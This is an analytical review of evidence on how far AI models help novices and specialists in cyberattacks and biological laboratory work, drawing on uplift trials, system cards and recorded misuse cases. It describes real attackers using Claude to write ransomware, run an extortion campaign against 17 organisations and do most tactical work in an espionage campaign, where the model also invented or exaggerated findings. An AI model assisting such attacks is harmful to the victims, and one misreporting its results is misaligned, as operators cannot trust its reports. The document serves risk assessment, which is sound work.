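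NeuroGrid teams entered as either human-only or AI teams rather than being assigned at random, so the elite teams with AI may have been better from the start. Its participants also supervised agents, whereas Basque's used an assistant built into their analysis software. Experience may help more when supervising an agent, in which case both results could be correct. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in another contest, many teams planned to cooperate with the AI but handed it entire tasks under time pressure. A team that does this performs about as well as the agent would alone, regardless of its members' expertise.

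None of these studies varied both the user's skill and the token budget.

### What specialists still do

Specialists still choose the targets. Carlini's team decided which programs to search and which kind of flaw to look for, while Mythos chose the files and selected the most promising Linux flaws. A criminal who will attack anyone can let a model choose even more. But someone who wants to break into a particular organisation has to find out which software it uses and how its network is arranged, and searching public source code does not reveal this.

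Specialists also sort real findings from false or exaggerated ones. In the exercise on AISI's own platform, asking a commercial coding agent to review the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems. An experienced engineer found that many of these problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit, and the method ended up needing the most human time. The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model took more preparation but gave more conclusive results.

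This burden falls mainly on defenders, who cannot safely ignore a report that might be real. False reports can overwhelm the volunteers who maintain free software, and Fort blames such reports for the end of curl's payments for vulnerability reports.

Judging how much damage a flaw could do is becoming easier to automate in some settings. Anthropic hired contractors to review 198 of Mythos's reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. On AISI's platform, the models' ratings were much less reliable because severity depended on how that system worked. Some apparent flaws were deliberate compromises, and protections elsewhere in the code had already dealt with others. An outside attacker would also lack this knowledge of the system, even with years of security training.

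## Can a novice with a model match a trained biologist on paper?

A laboratory plan can't be tested without a laboratory, whereas a hacker can simply run an exploit to see whether it works, so studies of what models contribute to biology on paper use questions with known answers or have experts grade written plans. On several sets of questions, novices with a model beat specialists without one. People without specialist training do less well at writing plans, where they have to decide what to ask the model and which of its answers to distrust.

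### Novices and eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. All had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with time limits of up to 13 hours. The models were leading ones from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

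Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The scores are low partly because answers on three of the sets earned no credit unless the participant picked out every correct statement from a list.

For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without models. Novices with models beat the experts on three. On virology troubleshooting, for example, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On molecular biology techniques, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

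The novices had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. No expert used a model, so the study also cannot show whether novices would match experts who had the same help.

### Users who scored less than their models

Models often did better alone than with a novice using them. For the written questions, the researchers gave each question directly to the models.

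| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology questions, people who could consult several models for an hour and a half scored about half as much as a model by itself, because they lacked skill.

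About 83% of the novices tried to verify what the models wrote, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so novices were probably discarding correct answers they could not recognise. They may also have used the wrong model for some questions. Only a third of their messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used most.

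A novice could have recovered most of these lost marks without learning any biology, by copying each question into a good model and submitting its answer. But this works only because a specialist had already written a precise question and listed the possible answers, while a person with a vague aim has to write the question first.

Copying also leaves many answers wrong, and novices are poor at spotting which ones. Those who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that loses one mark in an exam can ruin every later step of a laboratory plan. If a plan depended on ten answers, each with a 49% chance of being right, all ten would be right less than once in 1,000 attempts.

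Novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had come across the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early. The set also had only 18 questions, so the result is weak evidence that the novices added anything to what the model could do alone.

Models gave no advantage on the longest task, a virology task on which participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had been given the published paper the task was based on, and the researchers think this turned it into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which a specialist might already know.

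About 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers inferred this mainly from what participants wrote about their work, so the figure may miss some refusals. When the researchers ran four models on their own on the longest task, two refused most or all of the prompts.

### Trials with trained biologists

In an early OpenAI trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. The experts gained more on both measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4 is also far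 weaker than current models.

Such trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven AI developers, with a controlled trial of this kind, though it evidently did not count OpenAI's older study. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people in each group.

Anthropic reported a later trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks released with it in April 2026. Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence, and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. The 12 who used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the six who had only the internet.

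None of the protocols would have worked. The marking scheme listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these on average, compared with 6.6 for a group using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the best protocol still contained two. Even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out, and hands-on trials have to test separately whether people can do it.

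Anthropic also ran the model five times without a biologist. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, and *Section 2*, a summary of the card, reports an average score of 68% for them. On average, then, people with doctorates in biology added no more to the model's performance than the novices did.

The best biologist may have improved on what the model could do alone, since no run by the model alone had fewer than three critical failures. But the best of 12 attempts will usually beat the best of five even if both groups are equally good.

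### Who gains more, and who ends up further ahead?

One group can gain more from a model than another and still score lower. Suppose a plan needs 70 points out of 100 to work, and a model raises a novice's score from 10 to 50 and a specialist's from 60 to 75. The novice gains 40 points and the specialist 15, but only the specialist's plan works.

In a second trial described in the Mythos Preview card, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists in fields such as virology and biodefence consistently produced largely feasible scenarios with the same model. Yet the typical specialist rated its help only two out of four, which means it saves an expert meaningful time.

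The specialists rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, which may have inflated their lead. They also had other sources of knowledge, so the card cannot show how much of the lead came from the model.

Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression may be partly an illusion, because people have trouble noticing errors outside their own field. The same problem affects any study that asks novices how much a model helped them.

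Chemists reported the opposite pattern in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's summary of their tests, the model provided more to users who had more expertise and prompting skill. Users with the model but no specialist knowledge also did significantly better than a similar group with only the internet. In chemistry, at least, specialists may have gained more from the model than non-specialists and finished further ahead of them.

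One exercise in the same card suggests that a model can almost remove the value of narrow specialisation. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

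Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, but six teams are too few to establish this. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. A modest advantage for specialists would make this result less likely but still possible.

In the September 2026 repeat for Claude Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and that the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing technical details. For example, they saw that some proposed genetic changes would interfere with one another, which the model had not pointed out.

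Every biologist on these teams had a doctorate, and a second person supplied the skill in using the model that the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study lacked. The exercise is therefore evidence about replacing a world-leading specialist with an ordinary one, rather than about novices. This could matter to a well-funded group, because many more people have a doctorate in microbiology than are leading experts on one disease, but the group would still have to find somebody willing to help.

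### Asking and objecting

Trained biologists seem to get much of their advantage from asking good questions and challenging the answers. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it offered optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles, then readily revised the plans when somebody objected. Users who knew how to object caught more of its errors. The model almost never invented references, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, and only a reader familiar with the field would notice.

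Anthropic also had scientifically trained fellows from its own staff attempt a design task it normally gives to experts. The model did much of the design work, but the fellows needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. Reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, whereas the experts rated their own plans largely feasible.

OpenAI tested unskilled prompting more directly for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its account quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science gave short, open-ended prompts to a model without safeguards, imitating an adversary without specialist knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. But the experts could recognise a good idea if one appeared, while a real novice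 might not, and the test covered only the choice of a threat.

This difference between answering questions and developing a plan supports the argument that models will make experts dangerous first. It also helps explain why the studies disagree. When a question has a fixed answer, the model can supply it and the user's knowledge adds little. In open-ended work, the model tends to build on whatever the user proposes, adding detail to a poor idea without fixing it.

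### Newer models and a few graders

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested are now old. On the same kind of virology troubleshooting questions, their novices scored 27.7%, while Mythos 5.1 alone scores 58%. Experts scored about 22%, and Anthropic notes that the questions were within their own specialities. If novices could use Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards and copied its answers, they might score more than twice as high as the novices in the study. Nobody has repeated the full comparison with current models, so it is unclear whether novices would now make better or worse use of a model's ability.

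Other question sets have become too easy to be informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. A novice who copies the model's answers can match an expert on such tests, even if planning still requires expertise.

Written plans avoid this problem but depend on a small number of expert judges. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the scarce specialists needed for a new biological or chemical weapon. But it notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations, and that only three rated the model on chemistry. Two of those three compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it zero out of four.

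### What does a larger budget buy?

None of these trials varied how much people could spend on the model, and some of the automated tests used small budgets. In one of these tests, models had to study measurements of genetic sequences and design better sequences. Anthropic compared models on this task with 57 people from the top of the US labour market for such work, and found that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as the best of them.

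Each attempt was limited to one million tokens, which the outside reviewers price at about $50. They estimate that the human competitors had two to ten times as many resources, and suspect that the model could have done better with more. Anthropic also ran a version with two million tokens, a limit of 24 hours instead of two, and eight graded reports of earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This shows that the model can build on earlier work, but Anthropic raised the limits and added the reports at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated.

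## Does a model make up for missing laboratory skill?

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models could beat experts on written questions. Laboratory work has been much harder to improve. In the largest trial so far, models from mid-2025 did not measurably change how many novices finished a long series of tasks, although they seemed to help with individual steps. Some failures began with bad advice from the models, a problem that has been partly fixed in newer models.

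### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

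The five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Three of them formed the core series of steps: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method themselves, choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

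The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off, so safeguards probably had little effect on the results. The scientists who judged the participants' work did not know who had used a model.

Four people with models completed the core sequence, and five without. The table gives the success rates, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

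| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

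The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to the later steps.

### What can nine completions show?

Only nine people completed the work, so a small chance difference could have reversed the main result. If two more people with models had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

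Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The internet group's rate was 6.6%. At that rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The result is good evidence against the large jump the researchers had thought possible, but poor evidence against a doubling of the odds.

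The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the model also includes data from the other tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this method after the trial, so the estimate is more tentative than the planned comparison. The interval's upper limit is probably the most useful result, since it suggests that these models are unlikely to multiply these users' chance of success by more than 2.6.

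The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain supplies or join the separate tasks into one process. Even the 6% who finished might have failed if they had started from nothing. However, participants had only 156 hours, and a determined person could take longer.

### More tokens, no clear gain

Over the eight weeks, participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and at that price the heaviest user's tokens would cost at most $56. The whole trial cost $1.9 million according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. Much of that paid for running an experiment, but the comparison suggests that tokens may be a small part of a laboratory budget.

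People who used more tokens per session did not clearly do better. Hong and colleagues could test this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in token use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

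This comparison provides little evidence about what a large budget could do. The heaviest user's token total over eight weeks was less than 3% of the 50 million that AISI allowed for one attempt at a hacking exercise. A hacking agent can use its tokens to try things and read the results, but these novices had to carry out each experiment by hand and then wait for cells to grow.

The participants may also have used the models poorly, despite four hours of training. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some techniques better than text does. By the eighth week, people with models grew less convinced that the models helped, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

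General reasoning ability predicted success better than token use did. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Previous biology experience made no detectable difference, but the trial had excluded anyone with much of it, so this result does not mean that training is unimportant.

### A small pilot and some wrong forecasts

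An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favorable to the models, but only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task using harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

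After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group had finished. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, but its figures for the separate attempts add up to two. Specialists helped anyone who was stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt, so the pilot did not test novices working without any expert help. While designing the study, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio. Its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have.

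Most forecasters expected models to help much more than they did in the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them.

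The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Even without AI, they overestimated how well untrained people would do by a factor of more than four. This may be because people who have done a task for years forget how much they had to learn, but with only 17 virologists, the gap between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

After learning the result, the forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the danger. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. Under that assumption, the median was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. The forecasters evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles,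 since they did not expect a fivefold higher success rate to raise the risk fivefold.

### Wrong choices before the bench work

The trial's low success rates could mean that models cannot teach hands-on laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, offers a different explanation for part of the result. The researchers re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

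They focused on cloning, where participants had to choose the right components and method before starting the practical work. This choice needs no manual skill, so a model should be able to help with it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that some then used the wrong ones. The table shows the group's progress up to each person's last attempt.

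| Stage reached | People |
|---|---|
| Joined the group with models | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had therefore used an approach that could work, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. The gain from perfect advice would probably be smaller, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Even with a workable approach, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

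The models often gave bad advice in the conversations. The article *Bio hazards* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with models first requested cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

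Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts better, which matters for novices. Another trial might therefore find a larger effect, but even if better advice doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of the same size would fail to detect the improvement almost two times out of three.

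Results about language models often go out of date this quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened significantly. Most of the effects that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as inventing references. The part of the Active Site result that came from bad advice may fade in the same way, but the part that came from inexperience in the lab will remain unless models also get better at teaching.

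Current models have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next step. (The test is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the written questions that novices answered.) The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A specialist could supply such a hint in seconds, but a novice would not know that the model needed one.

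### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Scholars of past weapons programmes have long argued that practical know-how, or tacit knowledge, is harder to obtain than equipment. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, recorded the memories of people from cold-war bioweapons programmes. According to a summary of the argument by George Mason University (2024), where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches, even a thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily become the ability to make weapons, and much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share their methods and learn from one another. On this argument, new tools, including AI, also create problems that take new expertise to solve.

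Kathleen Vogel, another scholar who stresses tacit knowledge, was on the advisory board of the Active Site trial. People who share this view point out that earlier technologies, such as gene editing, also prompted warnings that untrained people would soon be able to make biological weapons. They argue that the lasting obstacles have been building a team with the right experience and integrating its members' work.

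Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds in *Bio hazards* that someone who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The 27 people who used the wrong components are an example. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an amateur's experiment may also fail because of a problem in the room or the equipment that an experienced worker would notice, and the amateur may not discover the cause for weeks, if ever.

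In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak say this argument has made people too confident. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures would take weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures would take years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that some forms of misuse would not require it.

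Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition, each year. These figures suggest that a person planning harm may already have basic skills. They do not show that someone could learn as quickly alone and in secret, because most of these graduates and students had teachers, colleagues and a lawful reason to be in a laboratory.

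The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that cell culture would be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But few people succeeded at the later tasks, and the core sequence required all three tasks.

The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, only about 2% of the internet group would have managed both, but at least 6.6% did. An average over all novices therefore understates what the most able ones can do, and a threat model may need to consider those people in particular.

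Others make stronger claims than Jia and colleagues. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center says that models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. The trial's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of these claims, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

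### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known example of a group that had money and trained members but still failed with biological weapons. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. It had also tried and failed to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. The online report *Bioweapons* says the group had a $1 billion budget and scientists with doctorates. The $1 billion is better read as the group's total wealth than its spending on biology, but a lack of money probably doesn't explain the failure.

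The same organisation did make a chemical weapon, so its trouble in biology probably came at least partly from lacking the right specialised skills. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that general scientific training is not enough, but it is a single case from long before language models. A model might have corrected some of the group's technical mistakes, but it would have helped less if members could not recognise bad advice or did not work well together.

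Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one specialist with access to an employer's laboratory did what a much richer group could not.

### What can money buy besides tokens?

Money can pay for a specialist's time, and even a little of that time may help a lot. In each group, at least one person who had failed the first attempt finished the second after only brief guidance from Los Alamos staff, though practice may have helped as much as the guidance. The hints in LabBench also suggest that a specialist could improve a model's decisions without doing the work themselves.

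Finding suitable people can be harder than paying them, even for a lawful project. According to METR's account of the Active Site trial, written by one of the trial's authors, the main barrier to running more such trials is a shortage of talent, particularly people who can organise them well. The trial took a team of four more than a year, although they could advertise openly and had $1.9 million to spend. Aum Shinrikyo drew on its own followers, so it did not have to recruit outsiders in secret, but this limited it to the skills its followers had.

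A buyer can also pay an outside laboratory to do some of the work. In a small example from the Active Site trial, participants in the cloning task could send their products to a company for checking and get the results within a day. This gave novices a reliable test of success, similar to the automatic checks that help so much in hacking. Yet fewer than one in five completed the task. When the check revealed a failure, participants still had to work out the cause and spend days on another attempt.

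Contract laboratories can take over whole stages of a project, which would remove the need for some manual skills. None of these trials allowed novices to outsource work, so their results can't be used to estimate how much it would help. The customer would still have to specify the work correctly, and the 27 people who chose the wrong components would have ordered the wrong ones. Outsourcing also involves other people, who may ask what the work is for, and some suppliers screen DNA orders.

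Automation replaces some manual work and involves fewer people. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models can write code to operate a liquid-handling robot. Someone still has to buy the robot, load it, keep it working and notice when the code does the wrong thing. Moving liquids accurately is also one of the easier skills to learn. About 80% of the novices in the Active Site trial managed it, so a robot that did only this would not have solved most of their difficulties.

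A model can take over more of the decisions when it receives results directly from a laboratory. In an experiment by OpenAI, a model proposed changes to a common laboratory method, received the results and proposed further changes. It found improvements even though the prompts were fixed in advance and nobody guided it between rounds. Scientists still carried out the experiments. OpenAI notes that the fixed prompts kept the model looking for new ideas when it could have gained more by refining its earlier good ones.

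## How skilled and well funded are the attackers caught using AI?

Recorded attacks show how much skill and money people have brought to misusing AI, because real attackers choose their own targets and either pay for a model or steal access to one. In a trial, researchers set the task and recruit the participants. However, the records cover only attackers who were caught, and investigators rarely publish what an attacker spent.

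Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which can examine how banned users worked with Claude. The table draws on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit* describes the Amazon investigation that the firewall case comes from.

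| Attacker | Prior skill | Money | What AI did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Low | Unknown, probably little | Wrote the malware | Seller could not fix faults alone |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Probably high | Unknown | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data, wrote demands | Some early tools failed to avoid detection |
| State-linked spies, 2025 | High | Well resourced | 80–90% of the tactical work | Invented or exaggerated findings |
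| Firewall attacker, 2026 | Low | No known state backing | Automated attacks on weak passwords | Attacker gave up on well-defended networks |
| Lone hacktivist, 2026 | Unclear | Used stolen access | Wrote an exploit, helped search networks and stolen data | No confirmed access to 28 of 42 targets |
| Group including students, 2026 | Some training | Unknown | Searched for new flaws around the clock | Some findings unconfirmed |

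### Novices who depended on the model

The ransomware seller is the clearest case of a model replacing skill. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. From at least January 2025, someone in the UK advertised ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet was offering capable malware. One sale of the cheapest kit would pay for 10 million output tokens even at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so the business probably needed little capital. Anthropic gives no figures for sales or victims, so it is unclear whether the kits earned anything.

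The same report describes North Korean workers who use false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies. Their wages help to fund the country's weapons programmes. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited their number. The newer workers apparently could not write basic code or a professional message in English without Claude, but they passed interviews and satisfied their employers. This is fraud rather than hacking, and the employers unknowingly helped by reviewing the work, so a worker who could not judge Claude's code could wait for a colleague to point out problems.

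### One person in place of a team

One extortionist used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. The extortionist used it to help decide which data to steal and how much to demand. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

This attacker gave Claude a file of preferred methods, and so was probably not a novice. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that a sophisticated individual can now do what might once have required a team. If so, the model mainly replaced labour, since the attacker might have managed any one of these intrusions alone but could hardly have managed 17 in a month.

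The espionage group had skill and money. In September 2025 it targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group, while MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack methods, describes a "likely China nexus". The group built a scaffold that coordinated several copies of Claude, but most of its hacking tools were free and public. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

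The model use may have been a small part of the group's costs. If each of the 30 targets took 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests on simulated networks, the total would be about $3,600 at the highest rate AISI paid in its March hacking exercises. This is a rough guess, but even ten times as much would be a minor expense for a government.

Despite these advantages, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A novice could test a password by trying it, but would need to know the subject to judge whether a stolen document is valuable or already public.

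### 600 firewalls and no software flaws

According to longform.social, an attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, which control the traffic entering a network, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group seeking money, and knows of no link to a state-funded group. The attacker used several commercial AI tools and got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, without exploiting any software flaws.

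The attacker went further into some networks, stealing password databases and trying to reach backup systems, which Amazon thought could be preparation for ransomware. But the attacker moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences. TechCentral.ie quotes Amazon's CJ Moses as concluding that the advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

A criminal who will accept any victim loses almost nothing by moving on to another. Someone determined to enter one particular well-defended company would not have had that option, so the 600 successes are weak evidence about the threat to such a company.

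### Who finds new flaws?

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It calls the attacks "familiar" and says none depended on an entirely new technique. Two of the cases involved previously undocumented flaws, but an attacker can exploit a new flaw with a well-known technique.

A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist used Claude to write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, which worked on at least four sites, and also built a search site that exposed people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic presents the campaign as evidence that AI can raise a low-level activist to the standard of a professional group, but does not establish what the hacktivist could do beforehand. The hacktivist tested the exploit on a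 private copy first, which may reflect experience or a suggestion from Claude.

The other case is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. Two members were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company. The group used AI agents to examine security products continuously, even while its members were away. It found several previously unknown flaws in one major product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A separate search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some of the group's break-ins still relied on weak or stolen passwords.

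These students had less experience than the specialists who usually do such work, but apparently more training than the ransomware seller. The recorded cases suggest that models help unskilled attackers do more with known techniques, while the people who find new flaws tend to know something about the field. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the pattern may not hold for stronger models. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, whereas Mythos, which is stronger, produced a working exploit for Anthropic engineers who had no formal security training.

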